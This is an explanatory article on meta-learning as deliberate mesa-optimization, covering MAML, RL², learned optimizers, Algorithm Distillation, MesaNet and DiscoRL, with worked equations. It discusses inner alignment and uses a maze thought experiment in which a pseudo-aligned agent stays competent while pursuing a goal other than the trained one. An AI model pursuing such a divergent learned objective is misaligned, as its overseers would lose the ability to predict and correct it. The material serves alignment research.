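# Systems trained to learn: meta-learning as deliberate mesa-optimization

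## How a system is trained to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which training produces a system that can itself learn. While an ordinary image classifier's abilities are fixed once training ends, a meta-learned system has a procedure for learning new tasks, and its ability on a given task depends on what it has seen of that task so far. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, trace the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them.

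Most researchers who build such systems want learners that need little data. The systems are also relevant to mesa-optimization, in which a training process produces a model that runs an optimization of its own, perhaps without anyone having planned it and perhaps toward a different goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this possibility and asked what would follow from it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Meta-learning researchers deliberately train for mesa-optimization, or something close to it, so there are actual systems to examine.

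### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, that determine its output for a given input. Training needs a measure of how bad the current weights are, called the *loss*. For a network that labels photographs, the loss might be the average penalty for wrong or unsure labels over a collection of photographs whose correct labels are known.

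*Gradient descent* is the usual way to bring the loss down. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Stepping against the slope gives the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$, the *learning rate*, for a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the gradient is not zero and the learning rate is small enough, the step lowers the loss. That is a promise about one step. It does not settle which of the many possible low-loss networks a run of a million steps will reach, and much of the worry about mesa-optimization lives in that gap.

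Gradient descent does not set the learning rate, the starting values of $\theta$, or the form of the update rule. Normally a person picks them in advance. Hospedales and colleagues describe meta-learning as the attempt to train these choices about how to learn, too.

### Acting for reward when part of the situation is hidden

In *reinforcement learning* the system, or *agent*, produces its own data by acting. At each time step it receives an *observation*, picks an *action* and gets a *reward*, which is just a number. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to an end. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

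$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning what it has observed into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. If the loss is minus the return, gradient descent applies here too. But the training algorithm has to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, because nobody supplies the correct actions.

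In chess, the board shows nearly everything that matters, so a policy can choose moves based on the current position and ignore how it arose. In a card game with a face-down discard pile, a player who remembers the discards knows more than the table shows. Problems like the card game are called *partially observable*. The best policy for them generally depends on the whole history of observations, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant.

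A *recurrent neural network* can hold such a summary. It carries a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each time step to the next, and computes the new hidden state from the old one and the latest input. The network therefore stores information both in its weights, which stay the same across time steps and change only in training, and in its hidden state, which changes at every time step as the network runs and is lost when the program resets it.

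In meta-learning, being new to a task is a form of partial observability. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that arrives in a customer's kitchen without knowing the layout or which drawer holds the utensils. In the survey's formal treatment, the identity of the task is the unobserved part of the situation, and the agent observes the current state, its own last action and the reward that followed. The task stays the same while the agent works on it, so the agent's history gradually reveals which task it is. A policy that uses this history well will therefore improve as it goes along without any change to its weights, so seen from outside it is a learning algorithm.

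### Two loops and one formula

Meta-learning runs two learning processes, one inside the other. The *inner loop* is the fast learning that happens within one task. The *outer loop* is the slow training process that works across many tasks and changes the learner's own parameters, here written $\varphi$. The outer loop looks for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\big[\,L_T(A_\varphi)\,\big]$$

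In this formula, $T$ is now a task, $A_\varphi$ is the learner that the parameters $\varphi$ define, and $L_T(A_\varphi)$ is that learner's loss on the task. Computing this loss requires running the learner on the task, so $L_T$ includes the entire inner loop. The tasks come from a distribution $p(T)$, the *meta-training distribution*, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over it. The outer loop adjusts $\varphi$ to minimize this average, which is called the *outer objective*.

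The formula covers several kinds of learner. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) took $\varphi$ to be the weights of a *learned optimizer*, a small network that computes the parameter updates for another network. They used gradient descent on $\varphi$ to minimize their outer objective, $\mathbb{E}_f[f(\theta^*(f,\varphi))]$, where $f$ is the loss function of a training problem and $\theta^*(f,\varphi)$ is the set of parameters the learned optimizer reaches on that problem. For an agent with a recurrent memory, $\varphi$ is the weights of the recurrent network and $L_T$ is minus the agent's return on the task. When the tasks are small labelled datasets, designers commonly split each dataset, train the learner on one part and score it on the other, so that the outer loop favours learning that generalizes to new examples.

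Within a task, the inner loop uses the $\varphi$ set by the outer loop and cannot change it. Beck and colleagues point out that training an entire learning algorithm this way takes far more data than training for a single task, and that the algorithm fits the meta-training tasks, possibly at the expense of others.

### Which of two machines pays more

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave a recurrent network one of the simplest problems that require learning, a repeated choice between two slot machines. In one version, a machine picked at random for each task pays out with probability 0.75, and the other pays out with probability 0.25. The network has 100 pulls per task, and each payout is worth 1. Before each pull, the network receives as input its previous choice, the reward from that choice, and the number of the pull.

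Suppose training has just begun, the weights are arbitrary, and the left machine is the good one. The program clears the hidden state. The network pulls left and gets a payout, which becomes an input at the next step and changes the hidden state. That change is part of the inner loop, but it is useless at this stage because the arbitrary weights don't yet use payouts to improve later choices. After the hundred pulls, the outer loop applies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the record. The algorithm shifts the weights slightly, so that choices that turned out better than expected become more likely after a similar history. Then the program clears the hidden state again, draws a new pair of machines and starts over.

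The better machine may change from one draw to the next, so training across thousands of draws favours weights that encode a rule for reacting to payouts over weights that record which machine was better. For this version, the ideal rule can be worked out by hand. Before the first pull, the odds that the left machine is the better one are 1 to 1. A payout from the left machine is three times as likely if it is the better one, so a payout moves the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second payout there makes them 9 to 1, or 90%. A blank from the left machine divides the odds by three, as does a payout from the right machine. An ideal player therefore needs only a running tally, up one for each result that favours left and down one for each that favours right, and pulls whichever machine is ahead. In a network that played this way, the hidden state would hold the tally, which the inner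 loop updates after each pull, and the weights would hold the rule for updating it, which the outer loop put there.

After training, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero. This stopped the outer loop, so any improvement between the first pull and the hundredth had to come from the inner loop. They also ran a harder version in which each machine's payout probability was drawn independently between 0 and 1, so a payout on the left gave no information about the right. They trained the network on 20,000 such pairs and tested it, frozen, on new ones. It lost less reward to wrong choices than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so an ordinary run may well have done worse. When they removed the reward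 from the network's inputs, it performed at chance because the inner loop had no evidence to learn from, even though the outer loop still used the rewards to compute its updates.

### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer*, a stricter term than "learner", as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings with the loss as its objective, and so is a planning program that compares possible moves. Somebody optimized the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, so good results alone do not show that it is one.

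"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process that searches for a model (the outer loop) the *base optimizer*, and the outer objective the *base objective*. If the resulting model is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*; "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below rather than above. The term refers to the whole network that runs the search, not a smaller agent inside it. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. No programmer specifies this criterion; it is whatever the outer loop happened to find that gave good results on the training tasks. The mesa-objective differs from the *behavioral objective*, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior and which even a bottle cap has in a trivial sense.

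By this definition, a learner need not be a mesa-optimizer. The ideal player of the two slot machines adapts to every new pair, but it only checks which machine the tally favours, which can hardly be called a search. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish *meta-optimization*, in which the model's assigned task is itself optimization. They put learned optimizers in this category and set them aside, because their concern is with search that arises when it happens to help with some other task. Recurrent agents are closer to that concern. Hubinger and colleagues cite the network of Wang and colleagues and a similar agent called RL², and in 2019 they judged that this line of work came closest of any existing machine learning research to producing mesa-optimizers.

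With two objectives in play there are two ways to go wrong. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. On the simplifying assumption that a mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, they summarize the relation between the two objectives as a pair of nested maximizations, here with $\varphi$ for the model's parameters:

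$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\varphi)\big], \qquad \pi_\varphi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \varphi)\big]$$

The base objective $O_{\text{base}}$ scores only the policy $\pi_\varphi$, so the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the score only through the policy it leads to. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training therefore get the same score, even if they differ greatly outside training.

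*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where all the doors are red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red would produce the same rewards. The agent is then tested in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue door, it is *robustly aligned*, which means that its objective agrees with the base objective outside the training mazes too. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it is *pseudo-aligned*, which means that the two objectives agreed on the training tasks but differ on others. It might also wander without reliably reaching either, in which case its skill has not carried over. The red-seeking agent is the troubling case because it is still good at mazes but uses that ability to reach the wrong place.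 This is a thought experiment, but it shows that one would have to observe a real system staying competent on new tasks while pursuing something other than the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues built their analysis around two questions: when training produces an inner optimizer rather than just a set of well-tuned heuristics, and how an inner optimizer's objective relates to the outer one. Both questions apply equally to systems that people deliberately train to learn.

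## What the designer supplies and what training finds

Hubinger and colleagues classify learned optimizers as meta-optimization rather than mesa-optimization, but toward the end of the same paper they describe recurrent agents such as RL² as the closest machine learning had come to mesa-optimizers. This looks inconsistent, because both systems are recurrent networks trained by an outer loop, and both improve something while their own weights stay fixed.

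Learned optimizers and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) differ in the task that the outer loop scores. A learned optimizer is scored on how well another network trains, so optimization is the task itself. One of the RL² agents had to find a target in a maze. It gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 points per time step, and it played several episodes in each maze before moving to another. The reward has no term for learning, but an agent that remembers where the target was reaches it sooner in the second episode, so training favours remembering. Hubinger and colleagues study optimization that arises because it helps with some other task, so they can consistently leave out learned optimizers and still take an interest in RL².

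In practice, the boundary between what the designer supplies and what training finds is blurry. A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" cites the learned optimizer of 2016 and RL² together as demonstrations that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. A learned optimizer is therefore still evidence that an outer loop can reach such algorithms, even though it falls outside the paper's subject. In RL², Duan and colleagues deliberately trained an agent to learn. They describe the agent's learning process as the thing they set out to optimize, and they drew a new task for every trial so that an agent with one fixed strategy would do badly. The agent was rewarded only for how well it did on the tasks, but the researchers' aim was to make it learn.

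A toy model in *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a reason why many varied tasks have this effect. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Some of those bits, $f(x)$, can go into making a model that does $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it runs. Each task then receives

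$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

because training has to spread its remaining effort over all $N$ tasks, while whatever the model does at run time goes entirely into the task at hand. Suppose, to have a number, that each bit of run-time optimization costs 20 bits of training. The total becomes $P/N + (1 - 20/N)\,x$. With fewer than 20 tasks, run-time optimization costs more than it returns, and with more than 20 it pays. Real tasks share structure that training can exploit once for all of them, so nobody should take the threshold literally. Still, whoever trains an agent on thousands of random mazes has in effect raised $N$ on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that anyone who wanted mesa-optimization in a system of that time would probably need an artificial set-up designed to induce it, and a task distribution of this sort is a good candidate.

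### Rule, objective and task

Trained learners differ in whether learning is the task or a means to it, and also in where the inner learning rule comes from. A person can write the rule, or the outer loop can find it. The inner objective can likewise be supplied or found. A program can supply the inner loop with a loss at run time, or the trained network may use a criterion that nobody wrote down. Only the second kind of criterion is a mesa-objective in the original sense.

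Meta-learning always needs some human design. Beck and colleagues remark that it moves human effort from writing the learning algorithm to building the training environments and choosing which parts of the algorithm to leave for training to find. Designers have left very different parts to training.

### MAML: a written rule and a trained starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left open only the starting point. In their method, MAML, the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop looks for initial parameters from which a few steps of it go a long way. With $\varphi$ for those shared initial parameters, one inner step on task $i$ is

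$$\theta_i = \varphi - \alpha\,\nabla L_i(\varphi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the inner step size, $L_i$ is the loss on a few examples from the task, and $\theta_i$ stands for the adapted parameters. The program then takes fresh examples from the same task and measures the loss of $\theta_i$ on them. Having done this for a batch of tasks, it makes the outer update

$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta\,\nabla_{\varphi} \sum_i L_i(\theta_i)$$

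with an outer step size $\beta$. The losses in the sum belong to the adapted parameters, but the update moves the initial ones. To work out how a change in $\varphi$ affects the loss at $\theta_i$, the program has to differentiate through the inner step, which already contains a gradient. With a single parameter, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL_i(\theta_i)}{d\varphi} = L_i'(\theta_i)\,\big(1 - \alpha L_i''(\varphi)\big)$$

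where the factor in brackets is the rate at which the adapted parameter moves with the initial one. Ordinary training on all the tasks at once has no inner step, so it would use the slope at the initial parameter, $L_i'(\varphi)$, and no such factor.

A made-up case shows what it does. Task A has the loss $\tfrac12\varphi^2$, which is lowest at 0. Task B has the loss $2(\varphi-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10 and curves four times as sharply. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses settles at $\varphi = 8$, close to B's minimum, because errors on B cost more. Now allow one inner step with $\alpha = 0.2$. That step covers a fifth of the distance to A's minimum but four fifths of the distance to B's, so a start far from B does little harm. MAML settles at $\varphi = 2$. Before any inner step, this is much the worse place to be, with a total loss of 130 against 40. After one step on each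 task the totals are 6.4 and 20.8, and MAML's start is ahead. (If one drops the factor in brackets to save computation, as Finn and colleagues did for comparison, the start in this example ends up at 5.)

In reinforcement learning the two updates keep the same form, but the agent has to collect the data by acting. It plays a few episodes with $\varphi$, uses them to estimate a gradient and adapt its parameters to $\theta_i$, then plays new episodes with $\theta_i$. The outer loop uses the score from these new episodes.

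A person wrote both the inner rule and the inner objective here. Training finds $\varphi$, which can encode a lot about what the tasks have in common, but training doesn't change what the inner loop minimizes. Finn and colleagues consider the written rule an advantage over recurrent learners, because a user with more data can take more gradient steps.

This division of labour is still in use. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) applies it to neural fields, networks that store a signal as a function from coordinates to values. The inner loop takes a fixed number of gradient steps on a short code for each signal, starting from a shared initial code, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a language model that keeps updating its weights while it reads, by predicting each next word of the text. An outer loop prepares the initial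 weights for this. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds an inner loop to released language models that were originally trained without one, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about long documents by 5.6 points.

### The same questions put to other learners

With a learned optimizer, people still supply the objective, but training finds the update rule. In *Celo2* (2026), for example, the meta-training program samples an optimization task, runs the learned optimizer on it for a number of steps, adds up the resulting scores, and uses the total to adjust the optimizer's weights. People choose which quantities the optimizer reads, and training determines how it uses them. The loss comes from outside the optimizer and changes with the task. The learned rule may still fail to lower the loss on an unfamiliar problem.

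With RL² it is harder to say where the objective comes from. In a sense the program supplies it at run time, because the network receives the reward as an input at every step. But nothing in the program makes the network treat that input as a quantity to maximize; training shapes how the network responds to it. A network might use a reward of 1 as a clue to which maze it is in, and head for the place where targets usually are in such mazes. On the training tasks, that could look just like pursuing reward.

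Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, supplied something else, namely examples of learning. They ran a hand-written reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it did from its first clumsy episodes onward. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each action from the history before it. The loss is

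$$-\sum_t \log P_\varphi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

with $a_t$ for the action that the original algorithm took, $o_t$ for the observation and $h_{t-1}$ for the earlier history. Rewards appear in the history, but the loss contains no return. A model that played perfectly from the first move would do badly on it, because the original algorithm began by blundering. Learning is the task here in an unusual sense, as the behaviour to imitate. The designers chose how the learner should look from outside and left training to find a computation that produces it. The result was not a faithful copy, since Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer learned new tasks from less data than the algorithm it imitated.

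A network layer with a built-in solver reverses this arrangement. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues built a language model in which certain layers solve a least-squares problem at every word. Each of these layers computes a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ from each word so far. It then uses the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes $\sum \lVert v - \Phi k\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on large entries, with less weight on older words. The researchers chose the squared error and the solver, but training determines how words become keys and values, and therefore the inputs and targets of the fit. Hubinger and colleagues described this option in 2019 as hard-coded optimization for which the learned part provides only the objective. They suggested that it might reduce the benefit of a second, unplanned optimizer elsewhere in the network.

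For an ordinary language model, people supply neither an inner rule nor an inner objective. The outer loss penalizes wrong predictions of the next word, and any learning within a text arises because it improves those predictions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, introduced the term *in-context learning* for this inner loop. The paper describes the model as able to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task", which leaves open how much the model learns from the prompt. A model that recognizes a translation exercise from two examples may have learned to translate during training, and have learned from the prompt only which of its skills to use.

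| System | Inner learning rule | Inner objective | Place of learning in the outer loop | Optimizer by the search-based definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Written (gradient descent); starting point found | Supplied: the task's loss | The task | Yes, counting the program that takes the gradient steps |
| Learned optimizer | Found | Supplied: the optimizee's loss, through its gradients | The task | Yes, counting the optimizee and its loss; the small network alone, no |
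| RL² | Found | Reward supplied as input; its use found | A means to reward | Behaviour cannot decide |
| Algorithm Distillation | Found, by imitating a written algorithm | Reward supplied in the history; its use found | The behaviour to imitate | Behaviour cannot decide |
| Least-squares layer | Written (a solver) | Form written; keys and values found | A means to prediction | Yes, if the solver works by search |
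| Language model | Found, if there is one | Found, if there is one | A means to prediction | Behaviour cannot decide |

### Which of them search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through candidates using an objective represented within the system. MAML's inner loop qualifies, since the paper gives gradient descent as an example of an optimizer. The trained network without the gradient steps does not qualify, because it is an ordinary classifier or policy whose weights are a good starting point for those steps.

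Whether a learned optimizer counts as an optimizer depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The small network turns gradients into updates and need not represent the loss. Together with the optimizee and the program that evaluates the loss, it forms a system that searches a space of parameters for low loss. Hubinger and colleagues include built-in parts when they discuss TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose builders made a search over possible futures part of the network's computation. They call it an optimizer by design. On that reading, both MAML and the learned optimizer qualify, though people wrote MAML's optimizer.

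The least-squares layer is the most instructive of the built-in cases because it exists in two versions. The 2023 version, described in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues), computes the best $\Phi$ with an exact formula that updates the previous solution whenever a new word comes in. The 2025 version starts from a trial answer and improves it step by step until the error is small enough. Given the same keys, values and penalty, and no discounting of older words, both arrive at the same least-squares answer up to rounding and the solver's tolerance. Only the second looks like a search, so a definition of mesa-optimization that requires search would include it and exclude the first, even though the two layers have the same outputs and their designers know every line of both.

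The name "mesa-layer", which *MesaNet* keeps, can also mislead. In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism that a model acquires in training, rather than one built into it. By that definition, the optimizer in their own mesa-layer is not a mesa-optimizer.

Outputs alone cannot show whether RL² agents, Algorithm Distillation transformers and language models optimize internally. An RL² agent that does well on slot machines may be comparing possible strategies or keeping a tally. Algorithm Distillation's loss depends only on the probabilities of actions, so a transformer that matched the original algorithm's every action might carry out something like its gradient steps internally, or it might have learned how such algorithms typically improve and reproduce that pattern. With language models, it is also unclear whether they learn a new task from the prompt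 or recognize one they learned in training. Answering these questions would require examining the networks' internal computations, and Hubinger and colleagues warned that even this may not be enough, because networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

Other authors use the vocabulary more broadly. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) applies the term mesa-optimization to in-context learning in general and cites Hubinger and colleagues for it. It observes that the inner algorithm can differ from the outer one in its learning rate, its way of updating and its built-in biases, which is true on any definition. But a network can have such an inner learning algorithm without searching for anything.

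### What follows from calling it deliberate

One may object that the word "deliberate" describes the designer, not the system. The best support for this objection comes from Hubinger and colleagues themselves, whose definition depends only on the algorithm a system runs. They also suggest that an ordinary game-playing agent with a flexible enough network could learn an algorithm similar to the one TreeQN's builders put in. If the two agents ran identical computations, they would make the same moves in every game, and an engineer who had only the two networks to examine could not tell which agent's algorithm was deliberate and which was a surprise.

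"Deliberate mesa-optimization" describes a way of producing a mechanism rather than a kind of mechanism. People set up training so that learning is rewarded, and leave the outer loop to find how to learn. RL² fits this description best, although what training finds is certainly a learner and only possibly an optimizer. Algorithm Distillation fits less well because its designers also showed the model what learning should look like. MAML does not fit because its designers specified the inner optimizer themselves.

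A successful RL² agent is weak evidence about whether inner learners arise readily in ordinary training, because its designers chose tasks that require learning within a trial. The agent would be about equally likely to learn if inner learners arose only when the tasks left no alternative, so seeing it learn hardly changes the odds between the two hypotheses. Learning in a model that nobody trained for it would change them more. In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues make a related point when they describe in-context learning under explicit meta-learning as "forced" by the training regime. For that reason, they turned to transformers trained only to predict the next element of a sequence, and reported an inner learning algorithm there as well. However, their sequences came from synthetic dynamical systems, and a model could predict them well by fitting the system's rule from the sequence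 so far, so training still favored learning, though less directly than in RL².

The same caution applies to objectives. MAML's inner loop lowers the task's loss because Finn and colleagues wrote that objective in, so it is not evidence about which objectives training tends to produce. How an RL² agent uses reward in an unfamiliar maze can be evidence, since nobody wrote that part. An inner algorithm's origin does not matter for studying how it behaves once it exists, for instance whether it still works with twice as many episodes as in training.

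## Learned optimizers and learned update rules

A network that trains other networks has to work on networks of any size. If it read all the gradients of a million-parameter network at once and output a million updates, it would need far more weights than the network it was training. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz et al.) avoids this by running one small recurrent network separately on every parameter. At each step, each copy receives its parameter's gradient and outputs a change to that parameter. The copies share their weights, $\varphi$, but each keeps its own hidden state, so two parameters with the same current gradient can get different updates if their earlier gradients differed.

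If the outer loop scores only the optimizee's final loss, only the last step of a run gives it information for training $\varphi$. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore minimized a sum over the whole run:

$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, f(\theta_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the optimizee's parameters after $t$ steps, $H$ is the horizon, and they set every weight $w_t$ to 1. This made training more efficient, but it also changed what counts as a good optimizer. Suppose that over four steps one optimizer brings the loss to 4, 3, 3 and 3, and another brings it to 8, 5, 2 and 1. The slow starter finishes lower, but the fast starter has the smaller sum, 13 against 16. Training on the sum therefore favours early progress, even at some cost to the final loss. (Cutting the runs into 20-step segments, as they also did, adds a bias of its own.)

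On small problems, Andrychowicz and colleagues' learned optimizers beat four hand-designed ones whose learning rates had been tuned for each problem. The problems were random quadratic functions and a small classifier of handwritten digits. On the digits, the learned optimizer had trained only on 100-step runs, but it stayed ahead in 200-step runs. It also worked on a classifier twice as wide and on one with a second hidden layer. It failed when they changed the activation function, the formula that each hidden unit applies to its input, from a smooth S-shaped curve to ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The task was still to lower a classifier's loss on the same digits, but the gradients now behaved differently over a run, and the learned rule evidently depended on the way they behaved in training.

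### One update, with numbers

Ten years later, learned optimizers can train language models, though fairly small ones, and common designs still apply one shared network to each parameter. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a standard one called small_fc. Its network has three layers and no memory. Instead, the program keeps running averages for each parameter and passes them to the network as inputs. The inputs include the current gradient, the *momentum*, which is an average of recent gradients, and a running scale, which measures how large the gradients have been regardless of sign. The network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, and the program makes the update

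$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where designers usually fix both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at 0.001. The exponential is always positive, so $d$ alone determines which way the parameter moves, and $m$ stretches or shrinks the step.

Suppose a parameter is 0.5, its current gradient is 0.2, and its momentum was 0.1. If the program keeps 90% of the old average at each step, the new momentum is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.11$. The network receives these numbers, a running scale of 0.2, and its other inputs. If it outputs $d = 0.8$ and $m = 700$, the step is $0.001 \times 0.8 \times e^{0.7} \approx 0.0016$, and the parameter moves to about 0.4984. If $m$ were 5, the exponential would be 1.005 and would barely change the step. A network that has just begun training has small outputs, so it takes small steps.

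Adam, probably the most widely used hand-designed optimizer, divides the momentum by the running scale and multiplies by a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, and ignoring a correction for the first steps of a run, its step here would be $0.001 \times 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.00055$. Adam's formula is one function of the inputs, while the outer loop can fit many. The update formula doesn't tie the sign of $d$ to the sign of the gradient, so a rule that moved every parameter uphill would fit the same design. Only its very poor score in the outer loop would rule it out.

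The designers shape the learned rule's outputs as well as its inputs. In Celo2, a hand-written calculation called orthonormalization evens out how strongly the proposed updates for a whole weight matrix act in different directions. The learned rule therefore only partly controls the final update to the optimizee.

A learned optimizer receives gradients of the optimizee's loss, but its outer objective can be different. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning agents. OPEN receives gradients of the loss used in PPO, a popular hand-designed algorithm. That loss is a stand-in for the return, which the outer loop uses to score OPEN. Training can therefore favour updates that are worse at lowering the PPO loss if the agents end up with more reward. OPEN's updates are also slightly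 random by design, because some randomness helps an agent explore.

### Mechanisms inside learned optimizers

The update formula shows little about how a trained network turns gradients into steps, so one has to examine the network itself. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) did this for recurrent optimizers trained on four small problems: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a curved valley often used to test optimizers), separating two crescents of points, and classifying handwritten digits.

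These optimizers learned to use momentum although nobody had built it in. In a recurrent network, momentum can take the form of a direction in the hidden state along which each gradient leaves a slowly fading trace. If 90% of the trace survives each step, about a third is left after ten steps. The update therefore blends recent gradients, which partly cancels back-and-forth movements. The analysis also found gradient clipping, which limits the update when the gradient is very large, so a plot of the update against the gradient flattens at both ends. Outer-loop training also produced learning rate schedules, a familiar technique in which the step size changes during the run.

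The novel mechanisms were new forms of learning rate adaptation, in which the gradients seen so far alter the step size. Adam already does something similar when it divides by the running scale, so only the way the learned optimizers adapt is new. Yuan (2020), reporting on the work for the technology site Synced, quotes the researchers as saying that they had isolated individual mechanisms but did not yet fully understand how an optimizer combines them.

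An outer loop scored on loss alone found techniques that people had arrived at through theory and long trial and error, probably because those techniques work well on training problems of this sort, whether a person or an outer loop finds them. But the architecture also favored these techniques. A small network that receives one parameter's gradients in order can do little except filter them, and momentum and clipping are filters. In small_fc, momentum is an input, so the outer loop did not discover it. None of the mechanisms compares candidate updates, which supports the view that the small network on its own is not a search.

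The appendix to *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* compares the mechanisms across the four problems and finds hints that optimizers become tuned to the problems they were trained on and perform worse on others. One would expect such tuning to produce failures like the one with ReLU in 2016.

### Learning what to aim for

In reinforcement learning, an outer loop can learn more, because the loss is also a design choice. Many algorithms train the agent to predict the *value* of a situation, which is the return it can expect from there. Suppose the agent predicts a value of 5, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation whose value it predicts as 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, temporal-difference learning, a standard hand-designed method, computes a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$ and moves the prediction from 5 towards it. Researchers call this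 *bootstrapping*, because the target contains one of the agent's own predictions. A learned optimizer could change how the agent's parameters move in response to that target, but the target would still come from a formula that a person wrote.

A DeepMind paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), replaced that formula with a trained network. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and a vector of numbers with no assigned meaning. A recurrent network processes 20 steps of experience backwards, so that later events can influence the updates for earlier steps. According to Goldie and colleagues, the network's inputs are the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability of the action taken, and the agent's vectors for the current and next situations. It outputs an update for the policy and another for the vector.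 Meta-training therefore determines both what the agent predicts and how it uses the predictions. DeepMind meta-trained LPG in toy environments such as small grid worlds, then used the resulting rule to train agents on Atari games that were not used in meta-training.

### DiscoRL

The same line of research led to DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. The project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a *meta-network* that defines the loss for each agent. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of third-party notes on the *Nature* article, gives a fuller account. Each agent outputs its policy $\pi$ and two vectors with no assigned meaning, $y$ and $z$. The vector $y$ depends on the observation, while $z$ depends on both the observation and the action. The agent also outputs two quantities whose roles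 people specified, an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy.

The meta-network reads a short stretch of experience backwards, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any episode endings. From these it computes targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The agent then takes gradient steps on

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

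where $D$ measures how far an output is from its target, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers the two outputs with assigned roles. The meta-network is small by present standards. Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, who converted one released version to another programming framework, gives its size as 754,778 parameters.

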